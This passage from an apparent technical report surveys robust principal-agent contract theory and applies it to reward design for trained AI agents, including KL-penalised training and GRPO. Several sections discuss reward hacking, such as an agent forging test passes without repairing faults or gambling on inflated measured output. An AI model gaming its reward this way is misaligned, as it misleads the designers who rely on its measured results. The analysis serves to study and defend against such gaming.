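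The guarantee holds only if the principal pays on output itself. If she pays αm, the same three steps guarantee a minimum for the measure but not for output. With a half share in the running example, a free action that raises m to just over 50 and produces nothing would draw the agent away from real work. She would then pay 25 for no output, a loss of 25 where she expected a gain of at least 25.

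The guarantee also assumes that both parties care only about their average payoffs. Carroll mentions a variant in which they maximise known utility functions instead. The best contract then makes one party's utility a linear function of the other's, so pay may not be linear in output.

Limited liability lowers the principal's guarantee from 75 to 25. Without it, she could let the agent keep all the output in return for a fixed fee of 75. The known action would then just break even for the agent, and she would receive 75 whatever the agent did. But an output of 50 would leave the agent owing 25 more than it had produced, and under limited liability she cannot collect that debt. If the minimum payment is a fixed amount other than zero, the best contract adds that amount to a share of output.

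The theorem requires the range of possible unknown actions to include the damaging ones. The result is the same if the agent has at most one unknown action, as long as that action could be anything. But the theorem fails if the principal can be sure that any unknown action closely resembles a known one. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, also mention work by Antić in which a different range of unknown actions makes a debt contract best, which pays the agent nothing for the lowest outputs.

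In Carroll's basic model, the worst case always involves output that costs the agent nothing, which seems unrealistic. He therefore also considers a principal who knows a minimum cost for each level of average output. A linear contract is still best if this minimum is a convex function, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. It may no longer be best if the minimum cost also depends on the spread of results. In Carroll's example, reliable output costs more than erratic output with the same average, and the best contract can include a term in the square of output.

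The guarantee shrinks if bad actions are attractive in themselves. Suppose an unknown action could give the agent a private benefit worth up to B, on top of its pay. Carroll shows that this is equivalent to adding B to every cost, so the guarantee in the running example becomes (10 − √(25 + B))². With a benefit of up to 11, the best share rises to 60% and the guarantee falls to 16. With a benefit of up to 75, there is no positive guarantee. He concludes that the model does not suit cases where the agent might steal the entire output.

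The guarantee also assumes that the principal and agent agree on the odds that go with each action. Rosenthal derives a linear bonus by dropping that assumption. The guarantee also assumes that the agent chooses whichever action is best for itself, which a trained agent may or may not do.

Finally, the principal commits to one contract. Carroll proves that letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts cannot improve the guarantee. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that choosing a linear contract at random can improve it, if the principal accepts an average over her own random draw as a guarantee.

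### When the principal observes more than output

A principal may see other things besides output, such as how long a job took. Carroll extends his theorem to a list of observed variables z₁, …, zₖ, where z₁ is output. The principal knows a minimum cost for each combination of their averages. Some best contract is then affine in all of them:

w = α₁z₁ + … + αₖzₖ + β.

The extra variables help because they carry information about cost. If the designer of a coding agent's reward knows that genuine repairs take a certain amount of computing time, she may be able to improve her guarantee by including running time in the formula. But output has to be one of the variables, so the theorem does not justify adding up several imperfect measures when she cannot observe output.

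Linear pay needs more modification when the agent's job is to find information. In the *Robust Incentives for Effort* summary, an expert investigates which decision would be best, and the principal later learns how things turned out. The best contract still pays the expert a share of a payoff, but that payoff may differ from what the principal's actual decision earns. It can instead be what the best decision from a shorter list would have earned, plus an adjustment that depends on events outside the expert's control. Using the shorter list can reduce how much the principal pays.

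### When only the average results are known

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* also arrives at a linear contract, for a principal who is unsure only of the spread of results, but the best share can be very different from Carroll's. In the running example, suppose the agent can only do the known work or idle for free. A quarter share is enough to make the agent work whatever the spread, so the guarantee is 75. In Carroll's setting, the same share guarantees nothing. The right rate for a linear reward therefore depends on what the designer doesn't know.

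*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) gives a short proof for this case. Suppose every action produces either zero or the maximum output, with probabilities that match the action's average output. Any contract then makes only two possible payments, so it works like the straight line joining its payments at zero and at the maximum. That line gives the same expected result for any other distribution with the same average, so the original contract's worst case can be no better than the line's. The principal can again drop any fixed payment.

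Zuo's main result covers an agent that divides its effort among several tasks, each with its own signal. With several signals there is no single pair of extremes to use, so the proof uses the concave closure, which is the agent's average pay under the most favourable spread, now a surface over its possible efforts. Zuo picks the efforts at which this surface is furthest above the agent's cost. A plane touching the surface there gives an affine contract under which the agent chooses the same efforts for the same average pay. Zuo then replaces this contract with a linear one whose rate for each task equals the marginal cost of effort on that task. The agent still chooses the same efforts, and the principal pays no more than before.

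In Zuo's model, the principal pays the agent based on signals, but her benefit depends on the agent's efforts, so the signals need not be output. This makes the model less restrictive than Carroll's for a designer who can reward only a measure. But the principal has to know every effort available to the agent and the average signals each one produces. If the agent inflates a signal in a way she hadn't considered, she doesn't know the average signals that effort produces, so the result no longer applies.

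Zuo also considers teams whose members don't know the spread either, and finds that if any member's contract is not affine, the only stable outcome is that nobody makes any effort. But an outcome counts as stable here only if no member would want to change its effort, whatever the spread is. This condition is strict, so the result doesn't show that real teams with non-affine contracts would stop working.

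### When someone stands between the principal and the agent

A principal often deals with a supervisor or a supplier who then hires the person doing the work. Walton and Carroll ask when linear contracts remain best in such chains, and their answer depends on two conditions, richness and responsiveness. Richness means that if the other side might respond to a contract with some pattern of output, it might also respond with any other pattern that has the same average output and at least as much average pay. Responsiveness means that changing the contract cannot make a previously impossible pattern possible if that pattern pays no more than before and every pattern that was already possible pays at least as much as before.

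Together, the conditions are enough to make linear contracts best. Richness puts the principal's worst case on the upper edge of the hull, where pay per unit of output is highest at the lowest average output. A line from zero through that worst point pays no more than the edge for lower average outputs and no less for higher ones. By Responsiveness, this linear contract still rules out the lower averages that the old contract ruled out.

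They then compare three chains in which a supervisor takes the principal's contract and writes one of her own for the agent. Linear contracts are best if the supervisor knows everything the agent can do. They are also best if she may know more than the principal but not everything, and so looks for the best guarantee herself. In this second case, if only one action is known, the best share is ∛(c/E[y]) and the guarantee is (∛E[y] − ∛c)³. Adding the supervisor to the running example raises the share from 50% to about 63% and cuts the guarantee from 25 to about 5, even though a linear contract is still best.

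A linear contract may not be the best one for the principal if the supervisor knows exactly as much as the principal. In Walton and Carroll's example, the agent can produce 105 at a cost of 50, produce 75 at a cost of 32, or idle. The best linear contract gives the supervisor two-thirds of output, which is 70 for the high output and 50 for the low one. To decide which output to encourage, she uses Carroll's formula to compare √70 − √50, about 1.30, with √50 − √32, about 1.41. The second is larger, so she designs her contract around the low output and passes 80% of her pay to the agent. The principal's guarantee is then 5.

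The principal could instead pay 70 for an output of 105 and nothing for any other output. The supervisor then has no reason to aim for the low output, so she designs her contract around the high one and passes on about 85%. The agent can now earn more from known work, which makes poor alternatives less tempting, and the principal's guarantee rises to about 5.42. This works only because the principal can predict the supervisor's reasoning. If the supervisor might know of even one action that the principal does not, a linear contract is best again.

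### How much a linear contract can cost

A contract with the best guarantee may still earn the principal much less than she could get if she knew everything. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* measures the possible shortfall. In a small example, the agent can produce 1 for free or 3 at a cost of 4/3. If the principal knows this, she pays 4/3 for an output of 3 and nothing for an output of 1, and keeps 5/3. A linear contract has to pay two-thirds of output before the agent will choose the better action, because the agent would also collect its share of the free output. That leaves her 1, the same as if she paid nothing.

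The shortfall can grow with every further option. Suppose the agent can produce 1, 10 or 100 for certain, at costs of 0, 8.1 and 97.2. It needs a 90% share of the output to choose 10 over 1, and a 99% share to choose 100 over 10. With a linear contract, the principal can keep at most 1, whichever action she aims for. A contract that pays 97.2 for an output of 100 and nothing otherwise leaves her 2.8.

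With n actions, the best contract can earn at most n times as much as the best linear one, and Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen show that some cases come as close to that limit as one likes. The limit follows from listing, in order of output, the actions that the agent would choose for some share of output. Each step up the list adds to the surplus, which is output minus cost. The agent gains nothing from a step at the share where it is just willing to take it, so the whole increase goes to the principal, who earns at least that much at that share. The total surplus is the sum of at most n such increases, so at least one share earns her at least 1/n of it.

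The paper gives other limits for cases with many actions. If the actions are grouped by average output into brackets of 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on, and they fall into K brackets, the best contract earns at most 2K times as much as the best linear one. Grouping by cost gives a similar limit of four times the number of brackets. So linear contracts do very badly only if there are many actions whose outputs and costs both vary enormously, and the authors think few standard models are like that. Having few possible outputs doesn't limit the shortfall, which can be arbitrarily large with only three. Nonlinear contracts can also fall short, since even the best contract that never pays less for higher output can earn as little as 1/(n − 1) of what the best contract of any kind earns.

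For smoother problems, Zuo finds the exact fraction of the maximum surplus that a principal keeps with a linear contract. Suppose that doubling every effort multiplies her benefit by 2 to the power k and the agent's cost by 2 to the power q, where k is between 0 and 1 and q is above 1. Her fraction is

q^(−k/(q − k)).

With q = 2 and k = 1/2, she keeps about 79% of the surplus. As k approaches 1, her share falls towards a half.

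These comparisons assume the principal knows all the actions and their odds. When she doesn't, a complex contract can lose its advantage. For example, under the contract that earned 2.8 by paying 97.2 for an output of 100, the agent only breaks even on the known work. It would prefer any free gamble with even a tiny chance of producing 100, so the contract guarantees the principal nothing. Paying the agent nothing, which is a linear contract with a share of zero, guarantees her 1, because the agent can produce that much for free. By Carroll's theorem no contract guarantees more, so the best linear contract guarantees as much as the best contract of any kind.

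A principal who is willing to estimate the probability that the agent has a hidden gamble may prefer the threshold to the linear reward. In the earlier example, the threshold earns her 10 more than the linear reward if the agent has no hidden gamble (82 against 72) and 27 less if it has one (45 against 72). On average, the threshold earns her more as long as she puts the chance of that gamble below about 27%.

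## When does a linear bonus beat a plain linear reward?

Carroll proved that a linear bonus (nothing up to a cutoff and a fixed rate above it) can never guarantee more than the best plain share of output when the agent may have unknown actions. Rosenthal found a setting where a linear bonus can guarantee more. In that setting, the principal knows everything the agent can do but not what results the agent expects.

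The agent in this model chooses a level of effort. To begin with, both sides know what each level costs the agent and how much output it produces on average. The agent may hold any belief about how output varies around that average, and it chooses the effort that it believes will maximize its expected pay minus cost. The principal uses her own beliefs about output to calculate how much she expects to keep. Her guarantee is the lowest such amount across all the beliefs the agent might hold.

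Only an affine scheme has an expected reward that depends on average output alone, so agents that agree on the averages can still disagree about what any other scheme is worth. For example, suppose a scheme pays a bonus of 30 for an output of at least 120, and two agents both expect high effort to produce 120 on average. With high effort, the bonus is worth 30 to the agent that is sure of producing 120, but 15 to the one that expects 110 or 130 with equal chance.

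### Paying for certainty

In Rosenthal's first example, output can be anything from 0 to 160. Low effort costs the agent nothing, medium effort costs 8 and high effort costs 20. The principal is certain that these levels of effort produce 40, 80 and 120 respectively.

With a 30% share, the agent expects 12 from low effort, 24 − 8 = 16 from medium effort and 36 − 20 = 16 from high effort. Rosenthal lets the principal break ties, so every agent chooses high effort and the principal keeps 84 on average. A smaller share would not induce high effort, because moving from medium to high effort costs the agent 12 and adds 40 to average output, so the agent needs at least 12/40, or 30%, of the added output.

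No other scheme guarantees more. If some agents put in medium or low effort under a scheme, she gets at most 80 from them, even if she pays them nothing. To guarantee more than 80, she needs high effort from every agent, and a linear scheme is the cheapest way to get it.

The bonus of 30 is cheaper if the agent shares her beliefs, because it would then work hard and leave her 90. But the agent that expects 110 or 130 would lose 5 on average by working hard. If it also expects exactly 40 and 80 from the lower efforts, it chooses low effort, and she gets 40. (Rosenthal considers only schemes without jumps, but pay that rises steeply just below 120 has the same problem.) She could raise the bonus until even the most doubtful agent worked hard, but that would cost more than the 30% share. Rosenthal calls the extra cost a "complexity penalty".

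His first theorem generalises the example. It assumes that both sides know the average output of each effort. It also assumes that the principal cannot rule out an agent that expects exactly that average, or one that expects either of two results with that average. Under these assumptions, the best scheme for getting the same effort from every agent is linear. No scheme can do this for an effort if a mix of other efforts would match its average output at a lower average cost. If medium effort cost 12 in the example, an even mix of low and high effort would also average 80 but cost only 10, so no scheme could get medium effort from every agent.

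### Giving up certainty

The second example changes only the cost of medium effort, from 8 to 5. High effort now costs the agent 15 more than medium effort, so the share has to be 15/40, or 3/8. The principal pays 45 and keeps 75. A share of 1/8 would get medium effort from everyone but leave her 70, so a plain linear scheme can guarantee her at most 75.

Rosenthal's alternative is max(y − 80, 0), which gives the agent everything above 80. Because its graph bends upwards, among agents that expect the same average result from an effort, the effort is worth least to one that is certain of getting that average and most to one that expects either 0 or 160.

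| Effort | What the agent may expect to earn, after costs | What the principal expects to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0 to 20 | 40 |
| Medium | −5 to 35 | 80 |
| High | 20 to 40 | 80 |

Some agents will choose medium effort and others high effort. None will choose low effort, because it can at best tie with high effort and ties are settled in the principal's favour. She expects to keep 80 either way, since she expects medium effort to produce 80 and earn the agent nothing, and high effort to produce 120 and earn the agent 40. She is therefore guaranteed 80, and no scheme can guarantee her more, because she keeps at most 75 if she insists on high effort from everyone and at most 80 from some agent if she doesn't.

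The plain linear reward has to pay enough to get every agent to work hard. The linear bonus lets some agents stop at medium effort, and the principal pays them nothing because the bonus is zero at the output she expects from them.

By Rosenthal's second theorem, some linear bonus always has the best guarantee under the assumptions of the first theorem if the principal does not require the same effort from everyone. A plain linear reward is a linear bonus whose cutoff is the lowest possible output. If she thinks every part of the output range has some chance of occurring under every effort, only linear bonuses have the best guarantee. If there are only two levels of effort, a higher cutoff does not help her, so a plain linear reward is best. The slope of one in the example is a coincidence.

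### How any scheme turns into a linear bonus

Carroll's proof lays a straight line on top of the pay graph. Rosenthal's puts one underneath.

Suppose the principal in the second example starts with a capped scheme, which pays half of output up to 100 and nothing for output above that. The most pessimistic agent possible expects each effort level to bring the lowest pay consistent with that level's average output. Under the cap, this agent expects output to be either 0 or 160. After costs, it expects 12.5 from low effort, 20 from medium and 17.5 from high, so it chooses medium.

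We can now draw a line that touches the graph's convex hull from below at the pessimist's choice, where output averages 80 and pay averages 25. Here the line starts at zero and reaches 50 at an output of 160, so the scheme is a plain 5/16 share of output. If the line ran below zero anywhere, the principal would pay zero there instead, and the scheme would have a cutoff.

The new scheme never pays more than the old one, since the line lies under the old graph. The new graph never bends downwards, so the pessimist's effort is still worth at least 25 to every agent. No other effort can be worth more to an agent than it could have been before. So if some agent now prefers another effort to medium, some agent would also have preferred it under the old scheme, which means the principal faces no new responses. She also pays no more for any of them. In the example, her guarantee rises from 40 to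 55 because she now pays 25 instead of 40 for medium effort.

The two proofs change pay in opposite directions, and Rosenthal explains why. Carroll's principal gains by making known work more attractive, because the agent then turns down the worst of its unknown options. Rosenthal's agent has no unknown options, so extra pay only adds to the principal's costs.

### Why a wider range of outputs brings back the straight line

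The third example keeps the costs and averages of the second but lets output go up to 250. An agent may now believe that low effort produces 250 with probability 0.16 and nothing otherwise. Under max(y − 80, 0), it then expects 27.2 from low effort. If it also believes that the two higher effort levels produce exactly 80 and 120, it expects only 20 from working hard. It therefore chooses low effort, and the guarantee falls to 40.

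Moving the cutoff or changing the rate cannot bring the advantage back. Rosenthal shows this with a single agent that believes the following:

| Effort | Chance of 0 | Chance of 80 | Chance of 120 | Chance of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Medium | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| High | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The averages are 40, 80 and 120, as required. For this agent, going from medium to high effort moves a third of the probability from 0 to 120. The extra effort is worth its cost of 15 only if the pay for 120 is at least 45. High effort gives an expected output of 120, so the principal keeps at most 75. By the same reasoning, she keeps at most 70 from medium effort and at most 40 from low effort. So no scheme can guarantee her more than 75, and giving the agent a 3/8 share guarantees her exactly 75.

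The example needs the wide range of outputs because, under low effort, output is zero with probability five-sixths. To average 40, output must be 240 the remaining sixth of the time. If output can't exceed 160, nobody can hold these beliefs, so the bonus could do better.

This agent also treats every scheme as if it were linear. It values the step from medium to high effort at a third of the difference between the pay for 120 and the pay for 0, which is what the step would be worth if pay rose in a straight line between them. The principal therefore gains nothing from a nonlinear scheme. Rosenthal connects this with evidence that many people misread nonlinear incentives as linear, and suggests that linear contracts may be "simple" in the sense that agents understand them.

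His third theorem gives general conditions under which a plain linear reward is best. Every belief with the right averages must be possible, and the output range must extend below the lowest average and above the highest by at least about 1.62 times the gap between them. On a scale from 0 to 10, a task where effort raises the average from 4 to 6 meets the range condition, but one where it raises the average from 2 to 8 does not. The range condition is stricter than necessary, since a linear reward is still best in the third example, which fails it at the lower end. When the conditions hold, the principal also gains nothing from offering a menu of contracts or choosing one at random.

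Rosenthal then relaxes the assumption that the two sides agree on the averages. If the output range is again wide enough, a linear reward stays best when the principal knows what averages the agent expects, even if they differ from her own. When she doesn't know, Rosenthal needs three more assumptions: no one believes that extra effort lowers average output, the principal values output itself, and one of the agent's possible beliefs implies the smallest gain from every increase in effort. The principal then sets the share for an agent with that belief, and any other agent works at least as hard. In the first example, if the agent might expect high effort to average 110 instead of 120, the principal would have to offer a share of 12/30, or 40%, to secure high effort.

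### When the agent is unsure what to believe

Rosenthal's agent has definite beliefs, which the principal cannot see. In *Knightian uncertainty and moral hazard*, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2011) study an agent whose own beliefs are imprecise. Under their conditions, the only optimal contract is a flat payment plus a bonus. It pays one wage for one group of outputs and a different wage for the rest, so it is a threshold bonus if the higher outputs earn the higher wage.

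Rigotti's earlier paper, *Imprecise Beliefs in a Principal Agent Model* (2001), explains why. The agent attaches a set of probability distributions to each level of effort, and it prefers one option to another only if the option is better under all of them. To get the agent to choose a level of effort, the principal therefore has to make it attractive even at the worst odds the agent considers possible. In one version, she has to make it better at those odds than any other level is at its best odds. The principal has a single estimate of the odds, which lies inside the agent's set.

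Suppose, with invented numbers, that the principal thinks high effort produces 50 with probability 0.2, and 100 or 150 with probability 0.4 each. The agent is sure only that the chance of 100 or more is at least 0.7, and that 100 and 150 each have a chance of at least 0.3. A bonus of 10 for reaching 100 costs the principal 8 on average and is worth at least 7 to the agent. Now suppose she instead pays 8 for an output of 100 and 12 for an output of 150. She still expects to pay 8, but at the worst odds the agent gets 8 with probability 0.4 and 12 with probability 0.3, which comes to 6.8. The incentive is weaker for the same expected cost because the agent values the extra pay for 150 at its own worst odds, while the principal pays for it at hers.

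A linear reward pays a different amount at every output. It does well in Rosenthal's basic model because everybody knows the average outputs, which are enough to work out expected pay when the reward is linear. Rigotti's agent is unsure of the averages too, so a linear reward leaves it unsure of its expected pay. With two wages, the only probability that matters to the agent is the chance of earning the higher one.

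Rigotti's argument for two wages is simplest when the agent chooses between two effort levels. With more levels, the best contract may need as many different wages as there are effort levels, unless further conditions ensure that only one alternative tempts the agent.

### When both sides fear the worst

Dumav and Khan (2019), in *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts*, return to linear pay by assuming that the principal has vaguer information than the agent. Both know the possible actions and attach a set of distributions to each one, but the agent's set lies within the principal's. Each judges a contract by the worst case under their own sets.

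Linear pay is attractive here because the agent's and the principal's worst cases coincide. Suppose an action might produce either 100 for certain, or 60 and 140 with equal chance. Under a bonus of 30 for reaching 100, the agent's worst case is the uneven results, which would earn it 15 on average. The principal's worst case is the steady results, which would leave her 70 because she would always pay the bonus. Together they can count on only 85, although output averages 100 either way. Under a 30% share, the agent can count on 30 and the principal on 70, which add up to the full 100.

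A nonlinear contract can beat every linear one in this setting, contrary to Dumav and Khan's conclusion that some linear contract is always optimal. Take the earlier agent that can produce 1 for free or 3 at a cost of 4/3, and suppose the first output is uncertain between 1 and 1.1 and the second between 3 and 3.1. The principal could pay nothing for outputs up to 2, let pay rise to 1.4 at an output of 3, and keep it at 1.4 above that. The agent then earns 1.4 for certain from the costlier action, which more than covers its cost, and the principal is sure of at least 1.6. A linear contract has to offer at least two-thirds of output to get the same action, so it guarantees her no more than 1. Dumav and Khan's proof wrongly rules out a switch to any action with lower pay, even though the agent may prefer such an action if it takes less effort. Linear pay does have the advantage of aligning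 the worst cases, but when the uncertainty is this small, the principal gains more by not paying for the free output.

Dumav and Khan expect their argument to fail when an experienced principal hires a novice, and refer to Lopomo and colleagues for that case. Their companion note, *Moral Hazard with Non-Additive Uncertainty* (2018), gives conditions under which a flat payment plus a bonus can secure a chosen level of effort, whether the principal knows more or less than the agent. It doesn't cover whether this contract is the cheapest way to do so. *Moral Hazard, Dynamic Incentives, and Ambiguous Perceptions* (Dumav, 2021) extends the idea of aligned pessimism to long-term contracts.

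### A mistaken belief is not a gamble

None of Rosenthal's agents is gaming its reward. An agent that settles for medium effort because it expects an even chance of 160 has misjudged its incentives. If the principal is right, output will be 80 and the agent will earn nothing. Rosenthal's theorems protect the principal from such misjudgements, but not from an agent that can really turn a steady 80 into a gamble on 160. He notes that his principal can safely use a scheme that bends upwards because she knows every action and what it produces.

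The second example changes completely when she lacks that knowledge:

| What the principal doesn't know | Guarantee with a 3/8 share | Guarantee with max(y − 80, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's beliefs about the spread | 75 | 80 |
| The agent's beliefs and the real spread | 75 | 40 |
| Whether the agent has other actions | about 42 | 20 |

In the middle row, medium effort really produces 160 half the time and nothing otherwise, so the bonus costs her 40 on average. The bottom row uses Carroll's test and assumes both sides agree on the odds of the known actions. Under the bonus, a free gamble with slightly more than a one-in-four chance of 160 is enough to draw the agent away from high effort. If hidden actions are her main worry, she should also lower the agent's share, since paying the agent a quarter of output guarantees her 45.

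The linear bonus gains the designer 5 if she is unsure only of the agent's beliefs, but loses her far more if she is also wrong about the work itself. She might reasonably use one if she has watched her coding agent closely and knows what it can do and how its results vary. The plain share is safer if she is still discovering the agent's abilities.

Neither the bonus nor the share helps against falsified readings, which Rosenthal's model leaves out. An agent that could fake a reading of 160 at no cost would collect 80 under the bonus and 60 under the share without doing any work.

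## Do the contract results carry over to agents produced by training?

Carroll and Rosenthal both study a principal who pays a worker out of the worker's output, where the worker dislikes effort. Neither assumption fits the training of an AI agent. The designer loses nothing by giving reward, and effort counts against the agent only if the training method penalizes it. Under these conditions, a linear reward does better than a linear contract, provided the designer can compute the reward from true output.

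### Reward is free

Carroll's best share, √(c/E[y]), is a compromise, because a larger share makes the agent care more about output but leaves the principal less of it. A designer gives up no output whether she sets the reward at 0.1 or 100 per repaired fault. She only wants average output to be high, and she can make the reward as large as she likes relative to the agent's costs. She can also make it negative, so limited liability no longer applies and a linear reward can keep falling when the agent does harm.

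A trained agent's reward costs no money, which removes much of the case for bonuses. In the earlier example of an agent that could work or coast, both the bonus and the linear share made the agent work, and output averaged 90 under both. The bonus left the principal more, 82 instead of 72, only because she paid the agent 8 instead of 18.

The same goes for Rosenthal's linear bonus. In his second example, a 3/8 share gets high effort from every agent, which produces 120. Under max(y − 80, 0), some agents stop at medium effort, which produces 80, and the principal benefits because she pays them nothing. If the principal gives up nothing by giving reward, the plain linear reward is better because it gets 120 from these agents instead of 80. Multiplying the bonus doesn't help, because an agent that expects medium effort to produce 0 or 160 at even odds, and high effort to produce exactly 120,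 still expects the same pay from both and chooses medium effort.

The figures below apply Carroll's worst case to a designer who pays nothing, using the known action that produces 50 or 150 with equal chance at a cost of 25. They are an original calculation, which assumes that output cannot exceed 150 and that the reward is so large that the cost of 25 hardly matters.

| Scheme | Worst alternative the agent might prefer | Guaranteed average output |
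| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear reward | Anything that averages 100 | 100 |
| Threshold at 150 | 150 half the time, otherwise nothing | 75 |
| Threshold at 50 | A steady 50 | 50 |
| Linear up to 100, then flat | A steady 75 | 75 |
| Linear bonus above 50 | 150 half the time, otherwise nothing | 75 |

No scheme can guarantee more than 100, since the known action may be the best the agent has. The linear reward therefore gives the highest possible guarantee. A smaller linear reward guarantees 100 − 25/α.

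### When the size of the reward matters

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the standard formula for training with a KL penalty of strength β. The best policy makes the probability of each attempt proportional to

q · e^(r/β),

where q is the attempt's probability under the reference policy and r is its reward. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all these weights by the same number, which cancels. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. With a reward of 0.1 per fault and β = 0.04, one extra repair multiplies an attempt's weight by e^2.5, or about 12.

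Many designers compare attempts at the same task using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of the rewards' spread. As a result, changing the reward's scale or adding a constant to it has no effect. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) notes that some versions skip the division. In those versions, the scale matters relative to β.

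*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) compares raw and normalised rewards when the reward is pass-or-fail and the penalty is strong. If the starting policy passes with probability p, its KL distance from the best policy is about p(1 − p)/(2β²) with raw rewards and 1/(2β²) with normalised rewards. Doubling the reward would quadruple the distance with raw rewards but wouldn't change it with normalised ones.

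The division also changes the objective of training. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain that with pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, GRPO raises 2·arcsin(√p) on each task instead of the pass rate p. The slope of this function is 2 for a task the agent passes half the time and about 4.6 for one it passes 5% of the time. A gain of one percentage point on the harder task would therefore outweigh a loss of two points on the easier one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias.

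A more serious problem arises when rewards can take more than two values. Vojnovic and Yun show that when GRPO compares attempts in groups of two, only the order of their rewards matters. Suppose a careful method always repairs seven faults, while a reckless one repairs eight with probability 0.6 and none otherwise, an average of 4.8. A linear reward should favour the careful method because its average is higher. But when GRPO compares one attempt of each kind, the reckless attempt scores +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, so training favours the reckless method.

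Larger groups do not remove the problem, according to a calculation made for this report. If all but one of the attempts in a group of G earn the same reward, the normalised reward of the odd one out is +√(G − 1) or −√(G − 1), however large the difference is. In a group of eight, a single reckless attempt among seven careful ones therefore scores 0.2 × √7, or about 0.53, on average, so training makes the reckless method more common, at least while it is rare. Without dividing by the spread of the group's rewards, the same attempt's expected score would be well below the group's average. A designer who chose a linear reward to resist gambling should therefore subtract the average but not divide by the spread.

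On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that the agent learns nothing from 44% of groups of eight attempts because every attempt in the group earns the same reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that the KL penalty then dominates the update, so training mostly holds the agent near its reference policy.

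### A guarantee for trained agents

The bound below is an original derivation, not a published theorem. It adapts Carroll's proof, in which, as Novikov puts it, a linear contract ties the principal's payoff to the agent's. Suppose training finds the policy that maximises

αE[y] − β·KL,

where KL measures the policy's distance from the reference policy. Take any policy that the designer knows training could reach, with average output E₀[y] and distance KL₀.

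1. The trained policy does at least as well on this objective, so αE[y] − β·KL ≥ αE₀[y] − β·KL₀.
2. KL is never negative, so αE[y] ≥ αE₀[y] − β·KL₀.
3. Dividing by α gives

E[y] ≥ E₀[y] − (β/α)·KL₀.

If the known policy is the reference policy, KL₀ is zero, and training cannot lower average output. The designer can often get a stronger guarantee by using a different known policy. Suppose the reference policy repairs all ten faults in one attempt out of a hundred. A policy that produced only those successful attempts would have a KL₀ of ln 100, or about 4.6. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.04, the trained agent must then repair at least 10 − 0.4 × 4.6, or about 8.2 faults on average, though it may use methods the designer has never thought of.

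A threshold bonus gives a weaker guarantee. The same steps show only that the agent reaches the target nearly as often as the known policy does, so it could produce nothing the rest of the time.

The argument works for any penalty that is never negative, such as a penalty on long answers. It does not transfer directly to GRPO, because GRPO divides rewards by their spread, which changes during training. Vojnovic and Yun also find that GRPO's own penalty behaves like a reverse KL, which measures the distance between the two policies from the other direction. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which also treats reward design as a principal-agent problem, notes that regularising the agent's response makes the optimal solutions differ from those of ordinary contract models.

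Like Carroll's guarantee, this bound requires the reward to be based on true output, y. If the designer rewards αm, where m is measured output, the bound applies only to m, so an agent that forges ten passes and repairs nothing still satisfies it.

A weaker penalty improves the guarantee when the designer rewards true output, but when she rewards a measure, the penalty may be the only thing that keeps the agent close to behaviour she trusts. If she relies on the penalty alone for a guarantee, it must be so strong that the agent learns almost nothing. With ten tests, the trained policy can gain at most 10α in reward, so its penalty β·KL is at most 10α. Pinsker's inequality, a standard limit on how far averages can differ between two distributions, then limits the fall in average repairs to 10√(5α/β). To keep that fall below one fault, α/β must be at most 0.002, so one extra passed test would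 raise an attempt's weight by only 0.2%. This is a worst case, and a milder penalty may still help in practice.

The bound also assumes that training works. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing the KL penalty easily caused training to collapse, while keeping it with a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented the collapse. The paper cites others who recommend removing the penalty and suggests that the collapse may be specific to its task.

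### Agents that fall short of the best response

Training rarely finds the exact maximum. If it stops δ short, the bound becomes

E[y] ≥ E₀[y] − (β·KL₀ + δ)/α.

A larger α reduces the effect of δ only if δ grows more slowly than α. But δ may grow as fast as α, because a training run that always reaches 95% of the attainable reward falls short by an amount proportional to α.

Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025) study the same weakness in ordinary contracts in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*. Their agent may choose any action whose expected payoff is less than δ below the best one, and the principal plans for whichever of these actions is worst for her. With all values and costs between 0 and 1, she loses at most 2√δ − δ compared with what the best contract would earn her if the agent always chose its best action. For a δ of 0.01 this is 0.19, so a small mistake by the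 agent can cause the principal a large loss.

To limit the loss to this amount, she mixes the original contract with one that pays the agent the whole value of the output, giving that second contract a weight of √δ. If the agent switches to an action that is worse for her, it loses at least √δ times what she would have lost under the original contract. The agent accepts only losses smaller than δ, so her loss from the switch is less than δ/√δ, or √δ. She also gives up a fraction √δ of what she would otherwise keep, which accounts for the rest of her loss.

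The remedy adds a small linear reward to whatever scheme the principal already has, but it does not make a purely linear contract best. As δ approaches zero, the problem becomes the ordinary one in which the principal knows every action, where a non-linear contract is often better.

An agent that learns by trial and error is called a no-regret learner if, over many rounds, its average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) shows that a principal facing a suitable no-regret learner can do at least as well as her guarantee against an approximate best response, with the learner's average regret per round replacing δ.

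Sometimes she can do better by exploiting how the agent learns. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, consider "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far lags well behind another's. In their example, success is worth 1 to the principal and the agent has three options:

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
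| --- | --- | --- |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate work | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Hard work | 1/2 | 1 |

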